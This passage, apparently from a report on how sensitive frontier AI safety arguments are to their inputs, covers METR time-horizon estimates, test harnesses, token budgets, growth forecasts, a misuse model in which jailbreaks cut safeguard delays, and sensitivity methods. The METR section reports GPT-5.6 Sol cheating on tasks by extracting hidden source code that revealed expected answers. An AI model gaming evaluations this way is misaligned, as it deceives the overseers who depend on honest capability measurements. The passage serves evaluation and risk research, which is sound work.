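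A developer that takes precautions on its own pays for them while its competitors do not. Whether several developers would hold back together may depend on how precisely they know the threshold. The economists Barrett and Dannenberg studied this question for climate change in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), with 500 student participants at the University of Magdeburg in Germany.

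The students played in groups of ten. Each could contribute up to 20 chips to a common pool, ten of them costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1. Every chip in the pool paid each member €0.05. If the pool fell short of a threshold, every member lost €15. Some groups knew that the threshold was exactly 150 chips. Others knew only that it was equally likely to be anywhere in a range around 150, and a computerised wheel picked the value after they had contributed. Before contributing, the students proposed a target for the group and made non-binding pledges.

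Theory predicts a sudden change in behaviour as the range widens. Suppose a group will reach the top of the range if its last player contributes enough. By withholding one expensive chip, that player saves €0.95, which is the chip's price minus the €0.05 it would have paid back. If the range is 10 chips wide, withholding the chip raises the chance of losing €15 by 10 percentage points, for an expected loss of €1.50, so the player should contribute it. If the range is 20 chips wide, the expected loss is only €0.75, so the player does better to withhold it. The better choice changes at a range of 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips.

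| Threshold | Groups that avoided the loss | Players who contributed at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 for certain; the other 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | None for certain; one had a 7% chance | 18% |

The results fit the prediction closely. Groups in the 140–160 condition failed even though they could afford to succeed. If everyone had contributed 16 chips, each member would have finished €12 better off than if everyone had bought only the cheap ones. Players beyond the dividing line still contributed some chips, mostly cheap ones, although the theoretical prediction is zero. With only ten groups in each condition, the experiment can't show whether a narrow range is worse than an exact threshold, but the difference between the two sides of the dividing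 line is highly significant.

Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 did not save a single group. If developers behave the same way, research that somewhat reduces uncertainty about the dangerous level of capability may not improve cooperation until the uncertainty is quite small. A single developer would still benefit from the research, because its own chance of crossing the threshold falls steadily as σ_T falls.

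Competing AI developers differ from the students in ways that make cooperation harder. A developer that pauses may lose customers to one that does not, whereas a student who contributed lost nothing when another player kept money back, apart from the effect on the pool. The students' contributions also added up, so one generous player could make up for a stingy one, but a single developer might cross a dangerous threshold on its own, however careful the others are. Each student bore a full share of the loss, while much of the damage from an AI disaster would fall on the public. If each student had stood to lose only €5, the dividing line would have been 5.3 chips, and even the 145–155 groups would have been on the wrong side of it.

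Other differences make cooperation easier for the developers. They are few, they deal with one another repeatedly, and governments can penalise them, while the students were anonymous and played for real only once. But the students knew the exact range and loss, and developers agree on neither. The experiment is therefore good evidence that uncertainty about a threshold can destroy cooperation suddenly, but it can't show how much uncertainty AI developers could tolerate.

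Developers could avoid part of the problem by agreeing on a limit that everyone can measure, even if nobody knows exactly where the danger starts. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) describes one such proposal, made in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower value means better prediction. Pachocki wants developers to commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can better understand and monitor their models. On OpenAI's data, GPT-4 had a log-perplexity of about 0.91, and Pachocki associates values below 0.8 with transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics.

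He acknowledges that developers use different test data, that perplexity does not correspond directly to particular tasks, and that longer reasoning can make a model more capable without changing its perplexity. The coverage mentions no other developer that has agreed to the idea.

Every developer would know where an agreed limit was, just as the students knew where the threshold was when it was exactly 150 chips. But the students automatically lost €15 if they fell short, whereas a developer that broke the agreement might lose nothing and gain a lead. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that when the threshold is too uncertain to deter anyone, countries need to create penalties, as they did with the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. AI developers would need an equivalent penalty for exceeding a limit on perplexity.

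## Which inputs do safety arguments for frontier AI depend on?

Even if developers knew exactly where the threshold was, they would still have to estimate how far their models are from it. Recent estimates have depended heavily on how testers score cheating, how they set up the test, how fast they expect capability to grow, and how long they think safeguards delay an attacker.

An analyst needs a numerical threshold to calculate a breakpoint for any of these inputs, and AI companies seldom provide one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored all 12 companies it examined below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. How widely these inputs vary is therefore easier to find out than their breakpoints.

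### Scoring a model that cheats

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model can work alone, because models usually finish much faster than people. METR has used the horizon to argue that particular models could not automate most AI research or keep themselves running outside human control.

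In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's predecessor to GPT-6 Astra. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer to one task. The estimated horizon depends on how METR treats these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
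|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and the middle interval extends beyond five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

Counting a cheating attempt as a success can overstate a model's ability, while counting it as a failure can understate it, because the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Leaving these attempts out removes all the data for several of the long tasks, which are the most informative. Leaving attempts out or counting them as failures also works only if METR notices the cheating.

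The estimate moves so far because of the way METR calculates it. METR (2026) gives the formula for the chance that a model completes a task:

p = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

where t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. It equals 50% when x is zero, which happens when t equals h. METR chooses the h and β that best fit the model's successes and failures.

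If a model fails many of the long tasks, those failures show roughly where its success rate drops below 50%. But METR has only about 230 tasks, and none is longer than 30 hours. When a model completes almost all of them, a few failures determine h, and rescoring them can change h substantially. METR warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

How long the tasks take people is also uncertain. When METR (2026) released its current set of tasks in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks it expected to take eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. That month, one of the lead authors warned in METR (2026) that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

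In March, METR tested how much other reasonable choices would change the results for recent models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Use only tasks that METR has kept private | Opus 4.6 falls by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Fit a different curve | Recent models fall by up to 35% |
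| Allow for errors in the human times | The best models fall by perhaps 30%, but anything from 0% to 60% is possible |
| Cap the human times at eight hours | Recent models fall by 10% to 15% |

All these changes lower the estimate, so they would widen a capability margin. The choice of tasks can raise or lower the estimate, often by a factor of two, and METR considers this the largest source of uncertainty.

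As a check, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. The estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better than the real ones. This happened because occasional failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it falls to 50% at a longer task length. A reviewer therefore can't assume that a longer estimated horizon always means a more capable model.

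Scoring mattered much less for an earlier model. In November 2025, METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, or 3 hours 50 minutes if cheating counted as success. METR believed that even a model with a 20-hour horizon would not pose a catastrophic risk by automating AI research or replicating itself. That figure is the closest its argument comes to a published breakpoint, but it is only a lower bound on the dangerous level. Counting cheating as success raised the horizon by 42%, while reaching 20 hours would have required a more than sevenfold increase.

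For GPT-5.6 Sol, the scoring rule is a key parameter if the dangerous level is between 11.3 and 270 hours. Even under the usual rule, the confidence interval extends to 40 hours, so METR could no longer rely on the comparison with 20 hours.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not fully automate AI research and had not reached the Critical level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, which led it to believe that the model was not far ahead of the best existing models at software and research.

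The trend gives some reason to doubt the 270-hour figure. If the longest horizon rose from 12 hours in February to 270 hours in late June, it would have doubled about every 28 days, while the fastest of METR's published growth rates has it doubling every 89 days. Such a sudden acceleration is unlikely but possible, and testers who discount every measurement that does not fit the trend will miss a real break in it. METR had a better reason for doubt here, because it had seen the cheating that produced the high figure.

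The benchmark scores are harder for outsiders to assess because they came from the company that wanted to release the model. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions, but warns that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Anthropic had a similar problem when it assessed Opus 4.6. According to a review by METR, the model had done too well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests for them to be informative. Anthropic therefore based its conclusion about automated research mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees all agreed that a model could not replace a junior researcher, as many as 17% of the whole staff could still disagree, at 95% confidence. Asking more employees would narrow that range, but it would not correct a mistaken view that most of them shared.

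### Setting up the test

A developer that uses a capability margin to argue that a model is safe has to assume that its tests brought out most of what the model can do. Bringing out these abilities is called elicitation. If elicitation is incomplete, the model's true ability is closer to the threshold than its score is.

A September 2026 result shows how large the effect can be. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the same benchmark when tested with two different harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test. The benchmark is a collection of simple games that come without instructions. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations so that earlier work remains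 available.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

The weaker result cost more, at about $26,000 compared with $19,000, so a tester can't assume that the more expensive run has come closer to the model's limit.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and the other harness to see how well a model does with the features its own developer designed for it. Both aims are sensible, but a safety argument has to consider the strongest set-up a user could realistically have. If a developer set a hypothetical capability threshold of 80% on a test like this one, its model would score about 17 points below the threshold with the Standard harness and 20 points above it with the other.

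OpenAI had found the same problem with its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI retained the model's reasoning and condensed long conversations. ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, already used both settings. OpenAI has an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support its explanation. OpenAI concludes that tests "rarely measure models in isolation" and also measure less visible choices about settings and prompts.

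A model does not always score best with its developer's own software. METR estimated a time horizon of less than an hour for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with the Codex software, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's own set-up. The two sets of tasks were not identical, so the comparison is rough, but it is a good reason to try several set-ups before relying on a low score.

Testers also have to decide how much computation a model may use on each attempt, and they usually set the limit in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests that the institute ran with the security company Irregular, using much larger token budgets than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the institute raised the budget from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

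Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. AISI suggests that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could take it over a capability threshold. If the gain per doubling were constant between those two budgets, it would be about 5.4 points. For a hypothetical threshold of 20%, the breakpoint would be a budget of about 14 million tokens. Many attackers could afford that, because an average attempt in AISI's tests cost about $10 even with a limit of 50 million.

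The token budget also has a large effect on time horizons. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that, at an 80% success rate, the horizon of the best models on cyber tasks rises from about 2 hours to 14 when the budget increases from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low limit cuts off the longest ones first. In one simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model finished with a budget below 30 million tokens.

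If a model's score is still rising when the test stops, AISI treats that score as a lower bound on the model's capability. A capability margin based on the score is therefore an upper bound on the true margin. A developer that reports the score as a best estimate leaves out an error that can only make the true margin smaller than reported.

How much extra computing improves a model's score depends on the task and the model. On HealthBench, a test of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code. METR saw only modest gains for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max beyond 5 million tokens per attempt, although AISI finds that newer models benefit more from large budgets than older ones did. A developer can plot the score against the budget to see whether the budget is a key parameter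 for a given task and model.

AISI does not say which threshold a model would cross, or at what budget. It is working on "minimum informative budgets", which are large enough that increasing them further would not let a model solve harder tasks. Testing at such a budget would remove most of the uncertainty about the budget, but not about the harness.

Low token budgets are still useful for comparing new models with old ones, and AISI deliberately limits its regular cyber tests to 2.5 million tokens for this reason. Without the limit, the latest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. Developers can use such tests to track progress, but should not use the scores to argue that a model is below a dangerous level.

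### Forecasting growth

A developer may also argue that its margin will last until the next round of tests. That depends on how fast capability is growing, and estimates of the growth rate change with the starting date. The table shows how long METR's 50% horizon took to double on its old and new sets of tasks, and how long a model with an eighth of the threshold horizon would need to reach the threshold, which takes three doublings.

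| Start of the trend | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Time to the threshold, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 590 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 392 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 266 days |

(For the trend from 2019, METR had to reuse its old results for the three earliest models, which is why the two figures are the same.)

The wait is proportional to the doubling time, so its elasticity is 1. The model's level on a fixed future date is much more sensitive to the doubling time. After one year, the model would be at 45% of the threshold at the slowest rate in the table, 87% at the middle rate, and more than 200% at the fastest. A developer that plans to test again in a year would still have a margin at the first two rates but not at the third.

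There is a good argument for using the most recent rate. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into a single index, finds that progress became 90% faster in April 2024 and that METR's horizons began growing 40% faster that October. If the pace really changed, a forecast that includes the slower earlier years is too optimistic. But a short period contains fewer models, so the estimate is less certain. A cautious developer would plan for the fastest rate that the evidence supports and test again sooner.

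The choice of tasks affects the estimated growth rate too. With the new tasks, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. This makes growth look faster, although the models had not changed.

In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had made its fitted curves too shallow. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. If the model in the example were 20% less capable than its developer thought, it would start at a tenth of the threshold instead of an eighth. With a doubling time of 89 days, this would add 29 days to the wait. Starting the trend in 2019 instead of 2024 adds 324 days, so the growth rate matters far more than a measurement error of this size.

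Later estimates mostly lie between METR's two faster rates. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* calculates that METR's horizon at an 80% success rate has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4 months if the data include Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. For its own cyber tasks, AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. For a developer an eighth of the way to a cyber threshold, that revision alone would have cut the expected wait from 24 months to 14.

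No single model has much effect on the 4.7-month estimate, which stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one is left out. But Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later did much better than the trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of faster growth.

The growth rate also depends on the computing budget. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend in cyber horizons was about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. As a rough illustration, growth 60% faster than the February estimate would shorten the doubling time to 2.9 months and the wait in the example to less than nine months. Because newer models make better use of large budgets, a tester who keeps the budget low underestimates both the models' current abilities and how fast they are improving.

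METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max uses a growth forecast to support a safety argument. METR wanted to know whether OpenAI could develop a dangerous model within the next six months. It drew many plausible combinations of growth rate and current horizon from its data, and allowed for the possibility that OpenAI already had equally capable models before the release. Its worst case, the 97.5th percentile of the results, was a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, which was still below 20 hours.

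METR did not publish a breakpoint for the growth rate, but its figures allow a rough estimate. Starting from 2 hours 42 minutes, the horizon would have to double about every 63 days to reach 20 hours in six months. That is faster than any rate in the table, so none of those rates alone would have removed the margin.

Opus 4.6, built by another leading developer, Anthropic, reached about 12 hours in February 2026, two months before the date of the forecast. That is close to METR's upper limit, the worst case, which METR expected to be very unlikely at OpenAI at the time. The result does not show that METR was wrong, because the forecast covered only OpenAI's models.

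METR acknowledged that a major breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing could make the forecast wrong. It relied partly on confidential information from OpenAI, which it did not independently verify, to judge whether its assumptions were reasonable. Past data can't show whether a breakthrough is coming, so anyone who uses such a forecast also depends on what the developer knows about its own plans and is willing to disclose.

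### Delaying an attacker

Once a model has a dangerous ability, its developer has to rely on safeguards. In the misuse model of Clymer and colleagues, safeguards work by costing a novice time. The assistant's contribution to risk is

U = R_post − R_none

where R_post is the yearly risk with the safeguarded assistant and R_none is the risk with no assistant at all. To calculate R_post, the developer needs p_post(t), the chance that someone succeeds after spending time t. It can find this by shifting p_pre(t), the same curve for an assistant without safeguards:

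p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here r is the number of harmful requests the assistant has answered, Q is the number of requests a novice would make per day without safeguards, and E(r) is the total time spent getting past the safeguards to obtain those answers.

Suppose, for illustration, that a novice needs 120 answers and would ask for four a day. With an unprotected assistant, this takes 30 days. If the safeguards cost half a day per answer, E is 60 days, and the novice needs 90 days to reach the same chance of success. (The earlier example of a safeguard that lengthens a 60-day project is a simpler version of this model.)

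The paper's formula for R_none seems to contain a misprint. It includes p_pre, the curve for the unprotected assistant, although the paper defines a separate curve, p_none, for people who have no assistant. With the printed formula, U could never be positive, because safeguards only delay success and so cannot make an assistant more dangerous. The formula makes sense with p_none in place of p_pre.

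The developer estimates E by paying a red team to get answers to a set of harmful requests. It grades each answer by how helpful it is compared with the unprotected assistant's, and records how long each member takes. A separate team measures how much time account bans would add. Clymer and colleagues want the red team to be more skilled than the novices and have at least the same resources, so that the measured delay is more likely to be too short than too long.

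The delay can still be much shorter in practice. Clymer and colleagues cite 2024 tests by the American and British AI institutes that found existing models highly vulnerable to jailbreaks. If someone publishes a universal jailbreak, E falls almost to zero for everyone. A plausible range for E must therefore extend nearly to zero, even if every red-team member took weeks. The paper does not give a breakpoint for E, and a developer would need its own estimates of the other inputs to calculate one.

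The equations also assume that novices keep making the same requests, in the same order, however long the safeguards delay them. If E is large enough, p_post can fall below p_none, and the assistant will appear to reduce risk by wasting attackers' time. Real attackers could stop using it, or use it only for the few requests that help them most. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that developers can make all of them conservative. In this case, a developer could assume that an attacker with the assistant always does at least as well as one without it.

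Because a universal jailbreak could remove the delay suddenly, Clymer and colleagues also simulate a sudden loss of the safeguards. In the simulation, novices begin their attempts at random times, and the safeguards stop working completely on a chosen date. Anyone partway through an attempt keeps their progress and then advances as quickly as they would with an unprotected assistant. The researchers repeat the simulation many times and add up the risk.

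The risk does not jump immediately, because novices still need time to finish their attempts. In the earlier example, this delay gives the developer three months before the risk crosses the threshold, which leaves a two-month margin if it responds within one month. But Clymer and colleagues chose the parameters for illustration, so these figures do not describe any real assistant.

The level of risk before the jailbreak and the speed at which it rises afterwards can also remove this margin. If the risk starts at 40% of the threshold and rises by 20 percentage points a month, it crosses the threshold after three months. If it started at 80%, or rose three times as fast, it would cross after one month, which leaves no margin for a one-month response. A developer that normally operates close to its risk threshold therefore has less time to respond when something goes wrong.

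A published jailbreak could also speed up the rise in risk by attracting people who would not otherwise have tried. The simulation assumes the jailbreak does not change the number or timing of attempts, so if many more people start at once, the risk could cross the threshold in less than three months.

The margin also depends on when the developer's one-month response time starts. In the main safety case, it starts when the developer identifies the rising risk, but a footnote includes the time needed to notice the problem. In the simulation, the three months start as soon as the jailbreak appears. If the developer takes two months to notice the jailbreak and another month to respond, no margin remains. Clymer and colleagues therefore want red teams to keep testing after release, watch for jailbreaks that others publish, and buy them on black markets when necessary.

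No realistic response would be fast enough to prevent harms that take only days, and Clymer and colleagues leave such cases as an open problem. A developer facing one would have to either restrict access before release or show that its safeguards are very unlikely to fail.

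## When does varying one input alone mislead?

A breakpoint shows how wrong one input can be if all the others are right. But in a misuse calculation, the number of attempts, the chance of success, the damage and the delay from safeguards may all be wrong at once. A one-way sensitivity analysis, which varies one input over its range while the others stay fixed, can miss combinations of errors that remove the margin. It also assumes the formula is correct, and a different formula may have a very different breakpoint.

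### Several small errors

In the invented misuse example, expected harm is 18 units and the limit is 25. Any one input alone must be 39% above its best estimate to remove the margin, but an increase of 18% in each of two inputs, or 12% in all three, is enough. If the analyst thinks there could be as many as 27 attempts a year and damage could be as high as 130 units, neither figure reaches its breakpoint (27.8 and 139), so neither input is a key parameter. Together, however, they raise expected harm to 31.6 units, which is above the limit.

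The chance of two errors occurring together depends on whether they have a common cause. Suppose attempts and damage each have a 10% chance of being 20% above their best estimates. Either error alone leaves a margin, but both together raise expected harm to 25.9. If the errors are independent, the chance of both is 1%. If one cause always produces both, such as a new tool that attracts more attackers and makes each attack worse, the chance is 10%. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that published efforts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependencies between the probabilities of different events.

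### The geometric objection

Saltelli and Annoni turned the problem of missed combinations into a geometric argument in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010), and hoped it would be "possibly definitive". Picture three inputs as the sides of a cube, with the best estimates at the centre. Moving one input at a time to the end of its range reaches the middle of each face but never a corner. All the points tested therefore lie inside the largest ball that fits in the cube. For an even number of inputs k, the ball's share of the volume is

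π^(k/2) / (2^k × (k/2)!)

Varying one input at a time can mislead when there are many uncertain inputs, because it leaves most combinations untested. If the input ranges are scaled to equal length, the possible combinations form a square for two inputs, a cube for three, and a higher-dimensional cube for more. One-way runs that start from the midpoint all lie within the largest ball that fits inside this cube. The ball fills 79% of the space for two inputs, 8% for six and 0.25% for ten. The runs cover even less than that, because they lie only on a few lines through the ball's centre.

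Global sensitivity analysis instead varies all the inputs together and measures how much each contributes to the spread of the result. If the runs are drawn at random and the input distributions are right, the share of runs over the threshold estimates the chance of crossing it, which one-way runs can't do. This works for any number of inputs because random runs fall in each region of the input space in proportion to its probability. They don't have to fill the space, and no practical number of runs could fill one with ten dimensions. Dividing each of ten ranges in half creates 1,024 regions, so 1,000 runs can't reach them all.

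The volume of untested space is also a poor measure of how much harm it contains. If harm rises steadily with every input, the worst combination is the corner where every input is at its bad end, and one extra run can test it. That corner may be too unlikely to matter. If ten independent inputs each have a 5% chance of being at their bad end, the chance that all ten are there is about one in ten trillion.

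One-way analysis works best when the calculation is linear, because the slope for each input is the same everywhere. But the analyst still has to add the effects together. If the margin is 7 units and two inputs could each reduce it by 5, they could remove it together even though neither could alone.

### How often researchers vary one input at a time

In *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019) checked how common varying one input alone is. They searched for journal articles from 2012 to 2017 that mentioned sensitivity analysis, models and uncertainty, and found about 6,000. They took the 20 most cited from each of 19 subject areas, since other researchers tend to copy those. After removing duplicates and unsuitable papers, they had 280.

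| | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Varied one input at a time | 34% |
| Used a global method | 41% |
| Method unclear, or no sensitivity analysis | 25% |
| Model clearly linear | 7% |
| Model clearly nonlinear | 61% |
| Linearity unclear | 32% |

The review gives several other figures for the share of inadequate papers. Its abstract gives 42%, which matches a table in an earlier version (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) where one-way and global analyses add up to 100%. Its conclusion gives "up to 65%", or just over 20% if every model of unclear linearity was linear. UABDivulga's *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016) reported a claim by Saltelli that 96% were wrong. If that figure came from a keyword search, like the one in an earlier study by some of the same researchers, the search would have missed papers that used simple global methods without naming them.

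All these figures count methods, not wrong conclusions. The reviewers did not rerun the analyses to see how many results would change, so "false" in the title is too strong. They also work on global methods, and they acknowledge in the earlier version that they speak only as a concerned group of scholars. The review is still good evidence that a method's use in well-known papers is a poor reason to trust it.

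Some of the reasons for varying one input at a time are innocent. Researchers learn to think in terms of slopes, and when they change only one input, they know what caused the result to change. Changing many inputs at once is also more likely to crash the model, although the crashes help to find errors in it. A less innocent reason is that an honest global analysis may produce a range too wide to be useful to whoever commissioned it. Analysts may then narrow the input ranges until the result looks better.

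### Interactions between inputs

Two inputs interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. In the misuse example, one more attempt adds 0.3 units of expected harm if the chance of success is 0.3%, but 3 units if it is 3%. A one-way analysis that holds the chance of success at 0.9% gives 0.9 units.

One-way analysis can show no effect even when changing inputs together would have one. Suppose the result is y = x₁ × x₂, and both inputs lie between −1 and 1 with a best estimate of zero. Changing either input alone leaves y at zero, but changing both can move it to 1 or −1.

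To include interactions, analysts divide up the variance of the result. Ratto and Saltelli, in *An Efficient Approach to Deal with the Curse of Dimensionality*, describe splitting it into terms for each input alone and terms for the joint effects of two or more. The first-order Sobol index, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, is the share that belongs to one input alone:

S_i = V(E(y | x_i)) / V(y)

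To calculate S_i, the analyst fixes the input x_i at one value, averages the output y over all the other inputs, and repeats this for other values of x_i. S_i is the variance of those averages divided by the total variance of y. If the inputs are independent, S_i is the fraction of the variance of y that the analyst could expect to remove by learning x_i exactly.

For a product of two independent inputs, the indices depend only on each input's relative spread, which is its standard deviation divided by its mean. The table assumes that both inputs have the same relative spread.

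| Relative spread | Each input alone | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 49.8% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 11% |
| 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 17% | 67% |

Interactions barely matter when analysts know the inputs to within 10%, but they account for most of the variance when the inputs are uncertain by large factors, as many in AI risk models are. An analyst who wants to ignore an input should check its total index, which is its first-order index plus all the joint terms involving that input. In the bottom row, each input has a first-order index of 17% but a total index of 83%.

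Variance is a poor summary when rare outcomes are extreme. Emanuele Borgonovo's delta compares whole distributions instead:

δ_i = ½ × E[ ∫ |f(y) − f(y | x_i)| dy ]

Here f(y) is the probability density of the result when every input is uncertain, and f(y | x_i) is the density once the analyst knows x_i. The integral measures how far apart the two curves are, and E averages this over the possible values of x_i. Delta is 0 if learning x_i doesn't change the density, and it can't exceed 1.

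The two measures can disagree completely. In an invented example, input A adds either 0 or 10 units of harm with equal probability, and input B has a 1% chance of adding 1,000 units. B accounts for 99.7% of the variance, but its delta is only 0.02, while A's is 0.5. (For separate values like these, a sum replaces the integral.)

Neither measure takes the threshold into account. If the threshold is 100 units, only B can remove the margin, but if it is 5 units, A is much more likely to be the cause. Saltelli and colleagues advise analysts to focus a sensitivity analysis on the question the model is used to answer. For a safety margin, that question is whether the result is over the threshold. One simple way to find which inputs matter is to sort the random runs into those over and under the threshold, then compare the inputs in the two groups. An input with a similar spread of values in both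 groups has little effect on its own, though it may still matter in combination with others.

### Nine models of cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) used delta on models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. The paper modelled nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model is a Bayesian network in which the yearly economic damage is the product of four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success, and the damage from a successful attack. The chance of success is itself a product, because the attacker has to complete every step, such as entering a network and then moving through it.

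The researchers estimated the factors for attackers with no useful AI, with the best AI of October 2025, and with a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in two hacking benchmarks. No data link benchmark scores to these factors, so they relied on judgment. Nine cybersecurity experts made estimates for ransomware attacks on small businesses, discussed them, and then estimated again. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five experts with different backgrounds.

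A computer then drew values for all the factors at once, many times. It took each set of values from a single expert, so that one person's high estimates stayed together. Murray and colleagues found that none of the four factors alone explained the spread in total risk, and that all four contributed similarly. They also calculated each factor's share of the increase due to AI. The factor with the largest share differed between scenarios, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker.

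This is a reason not to assume that every AI risk model has one dominant input, but the evidence is weak. Eight of the nine scenarios depend on simulated experts, which may have been too similar to one another. The models also leave out safeguards, giving attackers full use of the AI's abilities. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets past safeguards. That factor could be the key parameter for a developer whose safety case depends on them. The study also doesn't compare the risk with a threshold, so it cannot show which factors would remove a safety margin.

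In the ransomware scenario, where both human and simulated experts made estimates, the humans expected much larger increases in total risk, sometimes more than ten times as large. The two groups' probability estimates differed by less than 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were as much as 70% lower. Lowering one quantity by 70% divides the total by 3.3, while lowering three by 70% each divides it by 37. Replacing one group with the other can therefore change several inputs in the same direction, and an analyst who varies them one at a time will underestimate the effect.

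Nobody knows whether the simulated experts or the humans were closer to the truth. The simulated experts sometimes estimated less risk from an AI that could do harder tasks, even though their instructions said it could do all the easier ones too. One human gave the same estimate for a factor at every level of AI ability. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers in decisions. They also expect that a rare attack could do catastrophic damage, which experts find hard to reflect in a best guess and a range.

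### When the formula is wrong

Varying the inputs, singly or together, does not test the formula that connects them. For the invented safeguard that delays a 60-day project, the breakpoint of 45 days assumed that people give up at a steady rate. Suppose instead that those who have already persisted for a long time are less likely to give up. The share who finish might then be

share = (14/(60 + E))²

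where E is again the number of days the safeguard adds. At the best estimate of 90 days, this share is 0.87%, close to the earlier 0.67%. But the breakpoint for a limit of 3% falls from 45 days to 21. Since the plausible range for E was 40 to 140 days, E is a key parameter under the first formula and not under the second.

The heavier tail means there are more very persistent people, which makes the safeguard look better at that limit but much worse at a strict one.

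| Accepted share | Breakpoint, steady rate of giving up | Breakpoint, heavier tail |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 45 days | 21 days |
| 1% | 78 days | 80 days |
| 0.1% | 147 days | 383 days |

A developer could test the formulas against data on how long people persist with similar projects. Without a safeguard, the first formula predicts that 13.5% would last 60 days and the second predicts 5.4%, so records of a few hundred people could distinguish between them. Checking the tail at 0.1% would take records of many thousands of people.

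Analysts can also treat the choice of formula as another uncertain input and repeat the calculation with each candidate, as Draper did with six models of the Challenger data. This tests only the formulas someone has thought of. Saltelli and colleagues repeat a warning that sensitivity analysis measures a parameter's effect in the equation rather than in nature, and is pointless if the model represents reality badly.

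### When the calculated risk is tiny

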